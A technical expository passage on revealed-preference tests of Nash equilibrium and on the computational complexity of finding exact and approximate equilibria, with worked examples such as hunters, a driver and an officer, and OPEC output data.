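The methods described so far infer players' utilities by assuming that the players are in equilibrium. An analyst may first want to test that assumption by looking for behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium under any preferences. A single game can't provide such evidence, because any behaviour is an equilibrium if all utilities are zero. Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2013), in *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games*, exclude this explanation by requiring *strict* equilibria, in which anyone who deviates alone does worse. Even then, one observed pair of actions is always consistent with equilibrium, since each player may like the chosen action best.

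Economists therefore study the same players in several related games. The players' preferences stay fixed, but the actions available to them change, much as prices change for a buyer. Barman and colleagues point to experiments that already do this. In the ultimatum game, for example, one person proposes how to split some money and another can reject the offer. The dictator game is the same except that the second person cannot reject the offer.

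Two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and both hunt stag. Then the second hunter loses the option of hunting hare, and the first switches to hare. The second hunts stag both times, so the first has chosen stag over hare and then hare over stag against the same action. Unless the first hunter is indifferent between the two, no fixed preferences can make both outcomes Nash equilibria.

### Sprumont's two conditions

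In *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, Sprumont (2000) asks when a complete record of players' joint choices is consistent with Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Let $B=B_1\times B_2$ be the set of action pairs available to two players, and let $f(B)$ be the set of pairs they choose. The analyst observes $f(B)$ for every possible $B$. The record is *Nash-rationalisable* if some fixed preferences make $f(B)$ exactly the set of pure Nash equilibria for every $B$.

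The record passes if and only if it satisfies two conditions, which Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, restates in symbols. *Persistence under contraction* requires that

$$f(B)\cap B'\ \subseteq\ f(B')\qquad\text{whenever } B'\subseteq B.$$

A pair chosen in a large game must also be chosen in any smaller game that contains it, because removing actions only removes possible deviations. The hunters violate this condition if hare is the first hunter's only choice in the smaller game. The condition's second part covers ties when only one player has a choice. If an action chosen from the larger set is still available in the smaller one, every action chosen from the smaller set must also be chosen from the larger.

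*Persistence under expansion* requires that

$$f(B)\cap f(B')\ \subseteq\ f(B\vee B'),\qquad B\vee B'=(B_1\cup B_1')\times(B_2\cup B_2').$$

A pair chosen in each of two games must also be chosen when the games are merged. The merged game can contain outcomes that neither original game had, but no player can reach them from the chosen pair by deviating alone.

The test has force because $f(B)$ must contain *all* the equilibria. Players who are indifferent to everything have every pair as an equilibrium, so they fit only a record in which every pair is chosen in every game. But the requirement is demanding, since the analyst must see every equilibrium that the players would accept. Carvajal (2004), in *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains*, notes that failing such a test has a "reasonable excuse", which is that the missing equilibrium just happened not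 to be played. He drops the requirement and excludes indifference by assuming that best responses are unique. With continuous actions and finitely many observations, some data can still refute equilibrium, but the test is so weak that a researcher should expect, before seeing any data, that the players will pass.

Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, uses almost the same two conditions but assumes the players' preferences are known. The conditions then don't single out Nash equilibrium, because a rule that selects every outcome of every game satisfies both, even if some outcomes require players to act against their preferences. Crescenzi therefore adds two axioms about rationality: a combination of dominant strategies is always a solution, and removing strictly dominated strategies never changes the solutions. Sprumont's test doesn't need such axioms because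 the analyst can choose preferences that fit the observed choices.

The driver and officer game falls outside Sprumont's theory, since it has no pure equilibrium. Demuynck and Lauwers (2005), in *Nash rationalizability of collective choice over lotteries*, extend the test to mixed strategies, assuming that players maximise expected utility and that the analyst can see the probabilities they use. One of their examples translates directly to the driver and the officer:

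| Allowed rate of checks | Officer checks | Driver speeds |
|---|---|---|
| **0 to 35%** | 30% | 40% |
| **40 to 45%** | 42% | 40% |
| **Exactly 50%** | 50% | 50% |

In the earlier notation, the driver's gain from speeding is $(1-q)r+qc$ when the officer checks at rate $q$. The driver mixes at $q=0.30$ and at $q=0.42$, so the gain is zero at both. Because the gain is linear in $q$, it must then be zero at every rate of checks, which makes the driver always indifferent to speeding. In the last row, every rate of speeding would then be an equilibrium, but the record contains only one. This refutes equilibrium only if the analyst knows that the driver would have refused to speed at other rates. In practice, the analyst sees only how often the driver sped, which is consistent with indifference because an indifferent driver has to speed at some frequency.

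### When some games are missing

Sprumont's test also requires observing play for every combination of available actions, and there are over a million when two players have ten actions each. Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, asks what an analyst can do after observing only some of them.

His condition extends the idea of revealed preference to each player in a game. Write $s\,V_i\,s'$ if the players chose $s$ in some observed game in which player $i$ could have reached $s'$ by changing only their own action. Write $s\,W_i\,s'$ if a chain of such comparisons leads from $s$ to $s'$. *I-Congruence* requires that, for every observed game $S$ and every combination $s$ in it,

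$$\bigl[\,s\,W_i\,(s_i',s_{-i})\ \text{ for every player } i \text{ and every } s_i'\in S_i\,\bigr]\ \Rightarrow\ s\in f(S).$$

If the data reveal that every player prefers $s$ to everything they could reach by deviating alone, then the players must choose $s$.

I-Congruence is necessary for Nash equilibrium. It is also sufficient if the data are *closed*, meaning that for every observed game, the analyst also observes each game in which one player keeps all their actions and everyone else's action is fixed. For a ten-by-ten game, closure adds only 20 games in which any player has more than one action.

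Without closed data, the condition can miss a contradiction. In Galambos's example, player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 chooses L, M or R. The analyst sees four games, each with a single chosen pair:

| Game | Player 1's options | Player 2's options | Chosen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | U, D | L, M | (D, L) |
| **2** | U, D | M, R | (U, R) |
| **3** | U | L, M | (U, M) |
| **4** | D | M, R | (D, M) |

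Player 2's choice in game 3 reveals that she prefers M to L when player 1 plays U. If player 1 likes (U, M) at least as much as (D, M), then (U, M) is an equilibrium of game 1, but the players didn't choose it. So player 1 must strictly prefer (D, M). But player 2's choice in game 4 reveals that she prefers M to R when player 1 plays D. Then (D, M) is an equilibrium of game 2, and the players didn't choose that either, so no preferences can explain the choices in all four games.

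The data nevertheless satisfy I-Congruence, because they do not reveal how player 1 ranks (U, M) and (D, M). If we also observed the game in which player 2 can only play M and player 1 is free to choose, the data would violate the condition whatever player 1 did.

The contradiction comes from pairs that the players didn't choose. A chosen pair gives the analyst comparisons that must all hold. Suppose that each player has three actions and that the players choose only $(s_1,z_1)$. Since $(s_3,z_3)$ isn't an equilibrium, at least one player must want to deviate from it. Either player 1 prefers $(s_1,z_3)$ or $(s_2,z_3)$, or player 2 prefers $(s_3,z_1)$ or $(s_3,z_2)$, but the analyst doesn't know which. Four of the nine pairs pose this problem, because neither player could have reached them from the chosen pair by deviating alone. With four possible reasons for each, a single game allows 256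 combinations, and ten such games allow more than $10^{24}$. A buyer's purchases don't create this difficulty, because the analyst knows that the buyer preferred the chosen bundle to every other affordable one.

Galambos shows that checking whether arbitrary data fit Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, even with two players. The proof translates 3-SAT, the logic puzzle from Kuleshov and Schrijvers's hardness result, into a record of play. Each clause becomes a game with a particular unchosen pair, $(s_0,z_0)$, and a few further games rule out all but three reasons for not choosing it. For the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", player 1 must prefer $(s_1,z_0)$ or $(s_3,z_0)$ to $(s_0,z_0)$, or player 2 must prefer $(s_0,z_2)$. These three preferences stand for making $x_1$ true, $x_3$ true and $x_2$ false. Additional games ensure that the preferences can't make the same variable both true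 and false. Preferences that explain all the play therefore exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (This hardness is a problem for the analyst, whereas the hardness of computing an equilibrium is a problem for the players.)

The result makes it very unlikely that games have a simple axiom like the one for buyers. GARP and I-Congruence refer only to direct comparisons and chains of comparisons, and a computer can check any condition of this form in polynomial time. If such a condition worked for arbitrary data on games, it would give a fast method for every NP-complete problem, which most computer scientists think impossible. The published version of the paper, *Descriptive complexity and revealed preference theory* (Galambos, 2019), concludes that Nash equilibrium has no analogue of the strong axiom of revealed preference, a close relative of GARP.

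This matters less for an experimenter who can choose the games, because including the one-player games restores the simple test. Barman and colleagues also infer from their results that the hardness arises only when games *cross*, meaning that they overlap but neither contains the other. Galambos's first two games cross, since they share only the outcomes in which player 2 plays M. But avoiding crossings makes the test much less informative. Barman and colleagues show that some zero-sum game always fits if the experimenter only adds actions, the players choose one pair of actions in each game, and they choose that pair again in any smaller game that contains it. Similarly, some utility always fits a buyer whose budgets are nested.

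### Players who move in turn

*Game Theory via Revealed Preferences* (Ray and Zhou, 2000) studies games in which players move one after another, assuming that the analyst knows the game tree, including who moves at each point. It tests whether observed play is consistent with *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which players would act optimally even at points that play never reaches. If the tree is finite and no player is indifferent between outcomes, *backwards induction* finds the only subgame perfect outcome by solving the last moves first.

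For example, a firm can stay out of a market or enter it. If it enters, the incumbent either fights or shares the market. The analyst sees what happens in the full game and when one outcome is unavailable:

| Possible outcomes | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Stay out, fight, share** | Stay out |
| **Fight, share** | Fight |
| **Stay out, fight** | Stay out |
| **Stay out, share** | Share |

The choices in the last three rows would form a cycle if one person had made them all, but the preferences of two different players can explain them. The incumbent prefers fighting to sharing, while the entrant likes sharing best and fighting least. In the full game, the entrant stays out because it expects the incumbent to fight.

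The theory can still be refuted, since "stay out" is the only result in the first row that fits the other three. If the result were "share", the incumbent would share after a voluntary entry but fight after a forced one, although its options are the same. This violates what Ray and Zhou call *internal consistency*. If the result were "fight", the entrant would have entered and faced a fight even though it prefers to stay out, which violates *subgame consistency*. Their third condition is that no single player's revealed preferences form a cycle. Together, the three conditions are necessary and sufficient for the results to fit the theory when nobody is indifferent between outcomes and the analyst sees the result for every set of available outcomes.

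The content disappears if the analyst doesn't know the tree. Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, suppose that the analyst sees only which alternative a group selects from each set of available alternatives. They prove that some game always explains the selections, however erratic they are. For example, a group takes the apple from any pair that includes one, and the banana when the alternative is a coconut. Offered all three, it takes the coconut, which it never takes from any pair. The following game produces these choices:

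| Player | Chooses between | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Handing over to Ben or to Cara | Apple, coconut, banana |
| **Ben** | Apple and banana | Banana, apple |
| **Cara** | Handing over to Dan or to Eve | Banana, coconut, apple |
| **Dan** | Apple and coconut | Coconut, apple |
| **Eve** | Apple and banana | Apple, banana |

With all three fruits on offer, Ben would take the banana, Dan the coconut and Eve the apple. Cara prefers the coconut to the apple, so she would hand over to Dan. Ann can then get the banana through Ben or the coconut through Cara, and she picks the coconut. Without the banana, Ben would take the apple, and Ann would hand over to him.

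The proof assumes that everyone sees all earlier moves and has strict preferences. The analyst may also choose any finite tree, add as many players as needed, and put the same alternative at several endpoints. *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) extends the result to players who can be indifferent and groups that select several alternatives. Bossert and Sprumont note that if each alternative can appear at only one endpoint, as Xu and Zhou assumed in 2007, backwards induction again cannot explain some choices. So observed choices can refute backwards induction only if the analyst knows something about the rules of the game.

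### Opposed interests

Assumptions about the players' preferences also make a theory easier to refute. Lee asks when a complete record of pure equilibria could come from a zero-sum game. The two hunters' choices could not, if they accept both hunting stag and both hunting hare but neither mixed pair. Let $u$ be the first hunter's utility, with the first hunter's action written first and S and H for stag and hare. Since the second hunter's preferences would be the reverse, the two equilibria imply that

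$$u(S,S)\ \ge\ u(H,S)\ \ge\ u(H,H)\ \ge\ u(S,H)\ \ge\ u(S,S).$$

All four utilities must be equal, so the hunters should also accept the other two pairs. In general, if $(b_1,b_2)$ and $(b_1',b_2')$ are equilibria of a zero-sum game, so are $(b_1,b_2')$ and $(b_1',b_2)$. Lee calls this *interchangeability* and proves that it is the only condition that zero-sum games add to Sprumont's two.

An analyst can use the test to show that two players aren't in direct competition, without knowing their payoffs. The test also applies in a laboratory where the experimenter knows how much money each subject earns. Subjects who care only about earning more than their opponent turn a symmetric game into a zero-sum one, and their choices may reveal this. But the theorem needs data on every possible game. Lee gives an example with some games missing in which the choices satisfy Galambos's condition and satisfy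 interchangeability in every observed game, yet no zero-sum game fits them.

### Firms that choose quantities

In a *Cournot* model, firms that make the same product each choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on the total. Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013), in *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, test this model using only the price and each firm's output. They assume that each firm's cost function stays fixed. Demand can change in any way between observations, as long as a higher total would never raise the price within each observation.

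Without further assumptions, almost any data fit, the exceptions being some data sets in which a firm repeats exactly the same output. The model becomes refutable if *marginal cost*, the cost of producing one more unit, never falls as a firm's output rises. Let $P_t$ be the price at observation $t$, $Q_{i,t}$ firm $i$'s output and $\delta_{i,t}$ its marginal cost. A firm that maximises profit produces until another unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue, so

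$$\frac{P_t-\delta_{i,t}}{Q_{i,t}}=-P_t'.$$

The right-hand side is the steepness of the demand curve, which is the same for every firm. The data fit the model if and only if there are non-negative marginal costs that never fall as a firm's own output rises and that make the left-hand side non-negative and equal across firms at each observation. These conditions are linear, so a computer can check them quickly.

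Two observations of two firms can be enough to refute the model:

| | Price | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First observation** | 4 | 60 | 110 |
| **Second observation** | 10 | 50 | 100 |

In the second observation, firm 1 produces half as much as firm 2, so its gap between price and marginal cost must be half as large. Firm 2's gap is at most 10, since its marginal cost can't be negative. Firm 1's gap is then at most 5, so its marginal cost at 50 units is at least 5. In the first observation firm 1 produces 60 units, where its marginal cost must be at least as high, but the price is only 4.

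Carvajal and colleagues applied the test to monthly crude oil production from January 1973 to April 2009, by 12 members of the exporters' organisation OPEC and seven other countries. They divided the data into small groups of countries and short periods, partly to limit the chance that costs had changed in the meantime. For two OPEC members over three months, there were 28,644 such data sets, and 8,138 of them failed. The table shows the share of data sets that the test rejected:

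| Period | Two OPEC members | Three OPEC members | Two other countries | Three other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 28% | 54% | 44% | 75% |
| **6 months** | 65% | 89% | 83% | 98% |
| **12 months** | 90% | 99% | 96% | 100% |

These rates are high for a test that lets demand change arbitrarily every month. They are strong evidence against the model as a whole, including its assumptions about costs and monthly profit maximisation, but they don't show that OPEC is a working cartel. Countries outside OPEC failed the test even more often, so the cause may have little to do with OPEC. Data of this kind can also never refute a perfect cartel. If all the firms have the same tiny, constant marginal cost, how they divide production doesn't affect their joint profit, and at each observation some demand curve makes the observed total the most profitable one.

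### What a pass leaves unknown

Players who pass one of these tests may still have many different utilities. Suppose the two hunters satisfy both of Sprumont's conditions, and that when both are free to choose, they accept both hunting stag and both hunting hare. The analyst learns that the first hunter gains some amount $g>0$ by choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and some amount $k>0$ by choosing hare over stag when the other hunts hare. If the other hunts stag with probability $p$, the first hunter prefers stag when

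$$p>\frac{k}{g+k}.$$

This threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1. We also can't tell from the choices whether the first hunter would prefer both to hunt stag or both to hunt hare, since strategically equivalent games can differ on this. Ray and Zhou note the same limit for players who move in turn.

The added structure of the Cournot model narrows the possibilities but usually leaves more than one. Carvajal and colleagues give an example with two firms and five observations that fit the model. In the first, the price is 28, each firm produces one unit, and the firms' marginal cost could be anything from 0 to 8. Passing the test also doesn't establish how competitive the firms are, because firms that restrict output more than the Cournot model predicts would pass too, as long as they all did so to the same degree.

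Players whose choices fit Nash equilibrium may still be cooperating rather than acting independently. Sprumont shows that if two players choose a single pair of actions in every game and their choices fit Nash equilibrium, then under some other preferences those choices are exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes that two cooperating players would choose.

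## How hard Nash equilibria are to compute, and what that shows about behaviour

Zhang and colleagues doubt the equilibrium assumption even without such tests, because Nash equilibria are hard to compute. The strength of this argument depends on what "hard" means, and on whether what is hard for computers is also hard for people who learn by playing.

### A search that always succeeds

Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard. The typical example is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. Whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is a trivial question, since Nash proved that the answer is always yes, but finding an equilibrium is difficult.

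NP-hardness is also the wrong measure of how hard it is to find an equilibrium, as Megiddo and Papadimitriou argued in 1991. Suppose someone could quickly translate any 3-SAT puzzle into a game in which every equilibrium either gives a solution to the puzzle or shows that it has none. For every unsolvable puzzle, an equilibrium of its game would then be a short proof that no solution exists, and anyone could check it quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some unsolvable puzzles have no such proof, so they don't expect such a translation to exist. When the question is whether a game has an equilibrium with a special property, the answer can be no, and such questions can be NP-hard. Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a given amount.

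In 1994 Papadimitriou introduced PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. He defined it through a problem called *End of the Line*. Two small programs describe a huge graph whose nodes are all the strings of $n$ bits. One program gives each node's successor and the other its predecessor. The graph has an arrow from $u$ to $v$ if $v$ is the successor of $u$ and $u$ is the predecessor of $v$. Each node therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated nodes. The string of all zeros starts a path. The task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends.

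With three bits, the graph could look like this:

| Node | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| **000** | None | 011 |
| **011** | 000 | 101 |
| **101** | 011 | 110 |
| **110** | 101 | None |
| **001** | None | 111 |
| **111** | 001 | None |
| **010** | 100 | 100 |
| **100** | 010 | 010 |

One path runs from 000 through 011 and 101 to 110, another runs from 001 to 111, and the remaining two nodes form a cycle. The correct answers are 110, 001 and 111. At least one correct answer must exist because the path from 000 has another end, but this argument gives no quick way to find it. With 100 bits, the table would have about $10^{30}$ rows, and the path from the starting node could pass through most of them.

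PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to End of the Line, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. The Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 follows a path of this kind from one pair of strategies to the next until it reaches an equilibrium. In some games the path is exponentially long.

### Games that simulate circuits

In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) proved the reverse reduction, from every problem in PPAD to finding a Nash equilibrium, by constructing games that simulate circuits. Finding an equilibrium is therefore *PPAD-complete*, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

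The driver and officer game contains two logic gates, with the driver's probability of speeding and the officer's probability of checking as the values on two wires. The officer wants to check if the driver speeds more than a quarter of the time and not to check if the driver speeds less, so the officer's gate copies the driver's value. The driver wants to speed only if the officer checks less than a fifth of the time, so the driver's gate inverts the officer's value. No setting of 0 and 1 satisfies both gates. In equilibrium, the driver speeds a quarter of the time and the officer checks a fifth of the time. Both players are then indifferent, so neither gate determines its output.

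Liu (2026), in *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, starts from a general version of this puzzle called *Pure-Circuit*. Each wire has the value 0, 1 or "undetermined", and every wire is the output of exactly one gate. There are two types of gate:

- A NOR gate has two inputs. If both are 0, its output must be 1. If either is 1, its output must be 0. Otherwise the output can be anything.
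- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must copy it. Otherwise at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

Players with two actions, 0 and 1, can implement both gates. In a NOR gate, the output player earns 1/2 from action 1, and from action 0 earns 1 for each input player who chooses 1. If the input players choose 1 with probabilities $a$ and $b$, action 0 earns $a+b$ on average. The output player therefore chooses 1 when both inputs are 0, and chooses 0 when either input is 1. In a PURIFY gate, both output players earn 1 from action 1 whenever the input player chooses 1. From action 0, one of them earns a fixed 1/3 and the other a fixed 2/3. If the input player chooses 1 with probability $a$, the first output player is indifferent only at $a=1/3$ and the second only at $a=2/3$. Since $a$ can't equal both, at least one output player plays 0 or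 1 with certainty.

If the game has one such player per wire, any Nash equilibrium gives a solution to the puzzle. Solving Pure-Circuit puzzles is PPAD-complete, so finding equilibria of these many-player games is at least as hard.

*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2009) showed that two players are enough to make the problem hard. Roughly, each player now acts for many wires, choosing one wire and setting it to 0 or 1. A side game similar to matching pennies lowers the payoff of a player who chooses some wires more often than others, so in equilibrium the players choose every wire about equally often. A wire's value is the fraction of those times that its player sets it to 1.

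In this construction, each gate matters only a small fraction of the time, so a player who gets one gate wrong loses very little. The simulation therefore works only if the equilibrium is accurate. Suppose all payoffs are between 0 and 1 and each player has $N$ actions. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding even an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating, is PPAD-complete when $\alpha$ shrinks like one over a power of $N$. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find $\alpha$-approximate equilibria in time polynomial in both $N$ and $1/\alpha$.

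### Neighbouring problems that are easy

Several problems that look similar are much easier. For two players with $N$ actions each:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| **Check whether given strategies are an equilibrium** | About $N^2$ multiplications per player |
| **Find utilities that fit given strategies** | A linear program |
| **Find a correlated equilibrium** | A linear program |
| **Find a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game** | A linear program |
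| **Find a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game** | PPAD-complete |

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the joint probabilities $P(a,b)$. With ten actions each, there are 100 unknowns and 180 inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy $P(a,b)=x_a\,y_b$, because the players randomise independently, and this product makes the problem non-linear. In a zero-sum game the problem can still be solved linearly, because each player can look for the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, which involves only that player's own probabilities.

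The second row of the table is the analyst's problem, which is easy because the analyst takes the observed play as the equilibrium and doesn't have to compute one. So the hardness of computing equilibria affects only how plausible the equilibrium assumption is, and analysts can still infer utilities under it.

### Allowing a fixed error

Real players probably don't notice tiny gains, so a fixed error such as $\alpha=0.1$ may be a fairer standard. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that a crude approximation is easy to find. For any action $i$ of the first player, let $j$ be the second player's best response to $i$, and $k$ the first player's best response to $j$. The second player always plays $j$, while the first plays $i$ half the time and $k$ half the time. Each player's action is then a best response to the other's at least half the time, so neither can gain more than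 1/2 by switching.

Suppose the driver starts from Obey. The officer's best response is Rest, and the driver's best response to that is Speed. So the officer never checks and the driver speeds half the time. The driver's payoffs span a range of 5 and the officer's a range of 4. As a share of these ranges, the driver could gain 0.1 by always speeding, and the officer 0.25 by always checking. Both gains are well below the guaranteed limit of 1/2, but the result still describes the game poorly, because in equilibrium the officer checks a fifth of the time and the driver speeds a quarter of the time.

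Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games Using Simple Strategies*, found a method that works for any fixed error. Take an exact equilibrium, draw $k$ actions at random from each player's mixed strategy, and let each player choose uniformly among the draws. If $k$ is of the order of $\log N/\alpha^2$, then with positive probability every action's payoff against the sample is close to its payoff against the original strategy, and the sampled strategies form an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium. So an approximate equilibrium of this simple form always exists. The algorithm doesn't need to know the exact equilibrium, because it can try all the possible samples. That takes time

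$$N^{O(\log N/\alpha^2)}.$$

Computer scientists call this *quasi-polynomial* because the exponent grows only logarithmically with $N$. It is impractical. With 1,000 actions and an error of 0.1, $\ln N/\alpha^2$ is about 700, which gives roughly $10^{2100}$ possible samples for each player, even ignoring any hidden constant. Trying every pair of supports and solving a linear program for each is also infeasible, but it would take far fewer attempts, about $10^{600}$.

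Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that for some small fixed error this method is close to the best possible. His proof assumes that End of the Line takes nearly exponential time. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, describes an earlier argument that explains the form of the bound. Suppose the hard puzzle has $m$ wires, and let each player act for a block of about $\sqrt m$ wires at once instead of a single wire. Two such blocks typically share about one connection, so mistakes now cost the players a fixed amount. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, each player has $N\approx 2^{\sqrt m}$ actions. A puzzle that takes $2^m$ steps then becomes a game that takes

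$$2^m\approx 2^{(\log N)^2}=N^{\log N}.$$

This argument works only if the puzzle stays hard when a small fraction of the gates may fail. That assumption is known as the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, and Rubinstein avoided it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD.

Golowich's own result, also from September 2026, is about errors that shrink as the game grows. Blocks of equal size give a lower bound of about $N^{\log N/\alpha}$. He gives the two players blocks of different sizes, and allows the player with the larger blocks only a small, carefully chosen set of values. This raises the bound to

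$$N^{(\log N/\alpha^2)^{1-o(1)}},$$

which nearly matches the running time of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta as long as $\alpha$ stays well above $1/\sqrt N$. He assumed both the conjecture that OpenAI has since proved and the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD.

For larger errors, the difficulty depends on the number of players. In two-player games, polynomial-time algorithms have gradually improved from an error of 0.3393 in 2008 to 1/3 in 2023 and about 0.3095 in 2026. Nobody knows how much closer they can get to Rubinstein's constant. With $k$ players, a simple method guarantees an error of at most $1-1/k$, which worsens as players are added. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is partly unavoidable. For every fixed error below 1, even 0.99, there is a fixed number of players at which finding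 an approximate equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time, under the same hypothesis as Rubinstein's. This remains true even if the algorithm may ignore any fixed fraction of the players short of all of them.

Their proof turns a hard game into a larger one in which each player submits a sequence of possible outcomes of the original. In each of $t$ rounds, a filter reduces the total weight of the sequences to a fixed fraction $q$, starting with the outcomes in which the original players do badly. Players earn a payoff only from sequences that keep their full weight, so the average payoff is at most $q^t$, which is close to zero for large $t$. If the players' strategies did not contain an approximate equilibrium of the original game, some sequence would almost surely keep its full weight through every round, and each player could gain nearly 1 by switching to it. So if players cannot gain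 that much by switching, their strategies must contain an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The *exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD* is modelled on an older one. The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$. It is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean, that solves 3-SAT in time

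$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

apart from a polynomial factor. The version checked in Lean has a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with an independent refutation, also formalised in Lean. A month after that, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages.

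The saving grows extremely slowly. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the new exponent would not fall to half of $n$ until $n$ reached $2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's actual parameters that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so any input large enough to benefit would be too large for a computer to store.

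The PPAD version survives only because it is worded more loosely. It holds that End of the Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where $n$ is the length of the two programs and the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than $n$ by a factor of a power of $\log n$. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms save no more than that. The algorithms do speed up End of the Line, because the statement "this node is the end of a path" translates into a 3-SAT formula whose length is proportional to the number of gates in the programs' two circuits. If $n$ counts gates, a strict lower bound of $2^{cn}$ is therefore false for every constant $c>0$.

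Rubinstein's bound could withstand an even larger improvement. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose replacing ETH with a hypothesis from 1990, which in their reformulation excludes only 3-SAT algorithms that run in time $2^{n^{1-\epsilon}}$ for some fixed $\epsilon>0$. They show that many lower bounds based on ETH then survive with slightly smaller exponents. The same calculation works here. If End of the Line takes longer than $2^{m^{1-\epsilon}}$ for every fixed $\epsilon$, then substituting $m\approx(\log N)^2$ gives a lower bound of about

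$$2^{(\log N)^{2-2\epsilon}}=N^{(\log N)^{1-2\epsilon}}$$

for approximate equilibria, which is still more than polynomial.

The PPAD-completeness results don't depend on any of these hypotheses. They prove that finding equilibria is as hard as any problem in PPAD, but not how hard that is. A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can find equilibria would also prove that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, any solution that is easy to check would also be easy to find. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), so nobody had proved that no such algorithm exists.

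There is good indirect evidence, however, that PPAD is hard. Bitansky and colleagues showed in 2022 that it is hard if two cryptographic assumptions hold, one about repeated squaring and the other about *learning with errors*, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small errors. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) extends this kind of evidence to the PPAD problem of finding a point that a monotone function leaves unchanged. Equilibria are such points in games where each player wants to do more when the others do more.

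### Why players might not reach equilibrium

The computer scientist Kamal Jain's well-known objection to equilibrium is that if your laptop can't find it, neither can the market. Suppose that players who follow some simple rule always reach an equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds, whatever the game. A programmer could then find equilibria quickly by simulating the players. So if there is no fast algorithm for finding equilibria, there can be no such rule. The argument applies to every way of learning that a computer can simulate efficiently, however clever the players are.

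*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that players can fail to reach equilibrium for reasons unrelated to computing power. A rule for adjusting play is *uncoupled* if each player reacts to the others' actions and to their own utilities, but not to the others' utilities. This describes most real situations, since people rarely know exactly what others want. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Their counterexamples have only three players with two actions each and a single equilibrium, which anyone who knew all the utilities could work out by hand. In 2006 they showed that players who experiment at random and remember past rounds can reach equilibrium, but this can amount to finding it by trial and error.

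In large games, reaching equilibrium by trial and error takes too long. Deng and colleagues cite a result of Babichenko and Rubinstein for games with many players, each of whom has two actions and initially knows only their own utilities. To reach even a rough equilibrium, in which most players could gain little by changing strategy, they must exchange an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of players. The actions they observe count towards that amount, so learning from each other's play is no faster. The result doesn't depend on any assumption about P, NP or PPAD, and holds even for players with unlimited computing power.

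Together, these results are strong evidence against assuming Nash equilibrium in all large games, but much weaker evidence about any particular game an analyst observes.

### Hard games and ordinary games

PPAD-completeness is a worst-case result, which implies that any fast method must fail on some games. The games in the proofs encode large circuits, while the driver and officer game encodes only two gates. An analyst studying a market with three firms, or a penalty kick, has no reason to think that the players face a hard instance.

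Chen, Deng and Teng showed that, unless PPAD problems have fast randomised algorithms, slightly perturbing the payoffs of a hard game at random doesn't generally make it easy, so the hardness doesn't depend on exact payoffs. But Bárány, Vempala and Vetta found that most two-player games with random payoffs have an equilibrium in which both players use very few actions, so a simple search finds it quickly. Real games are neither random nor designed to encode circuits, and we can't tell from these results which of the two they resemble more, or therefore how common hard games are in practice.

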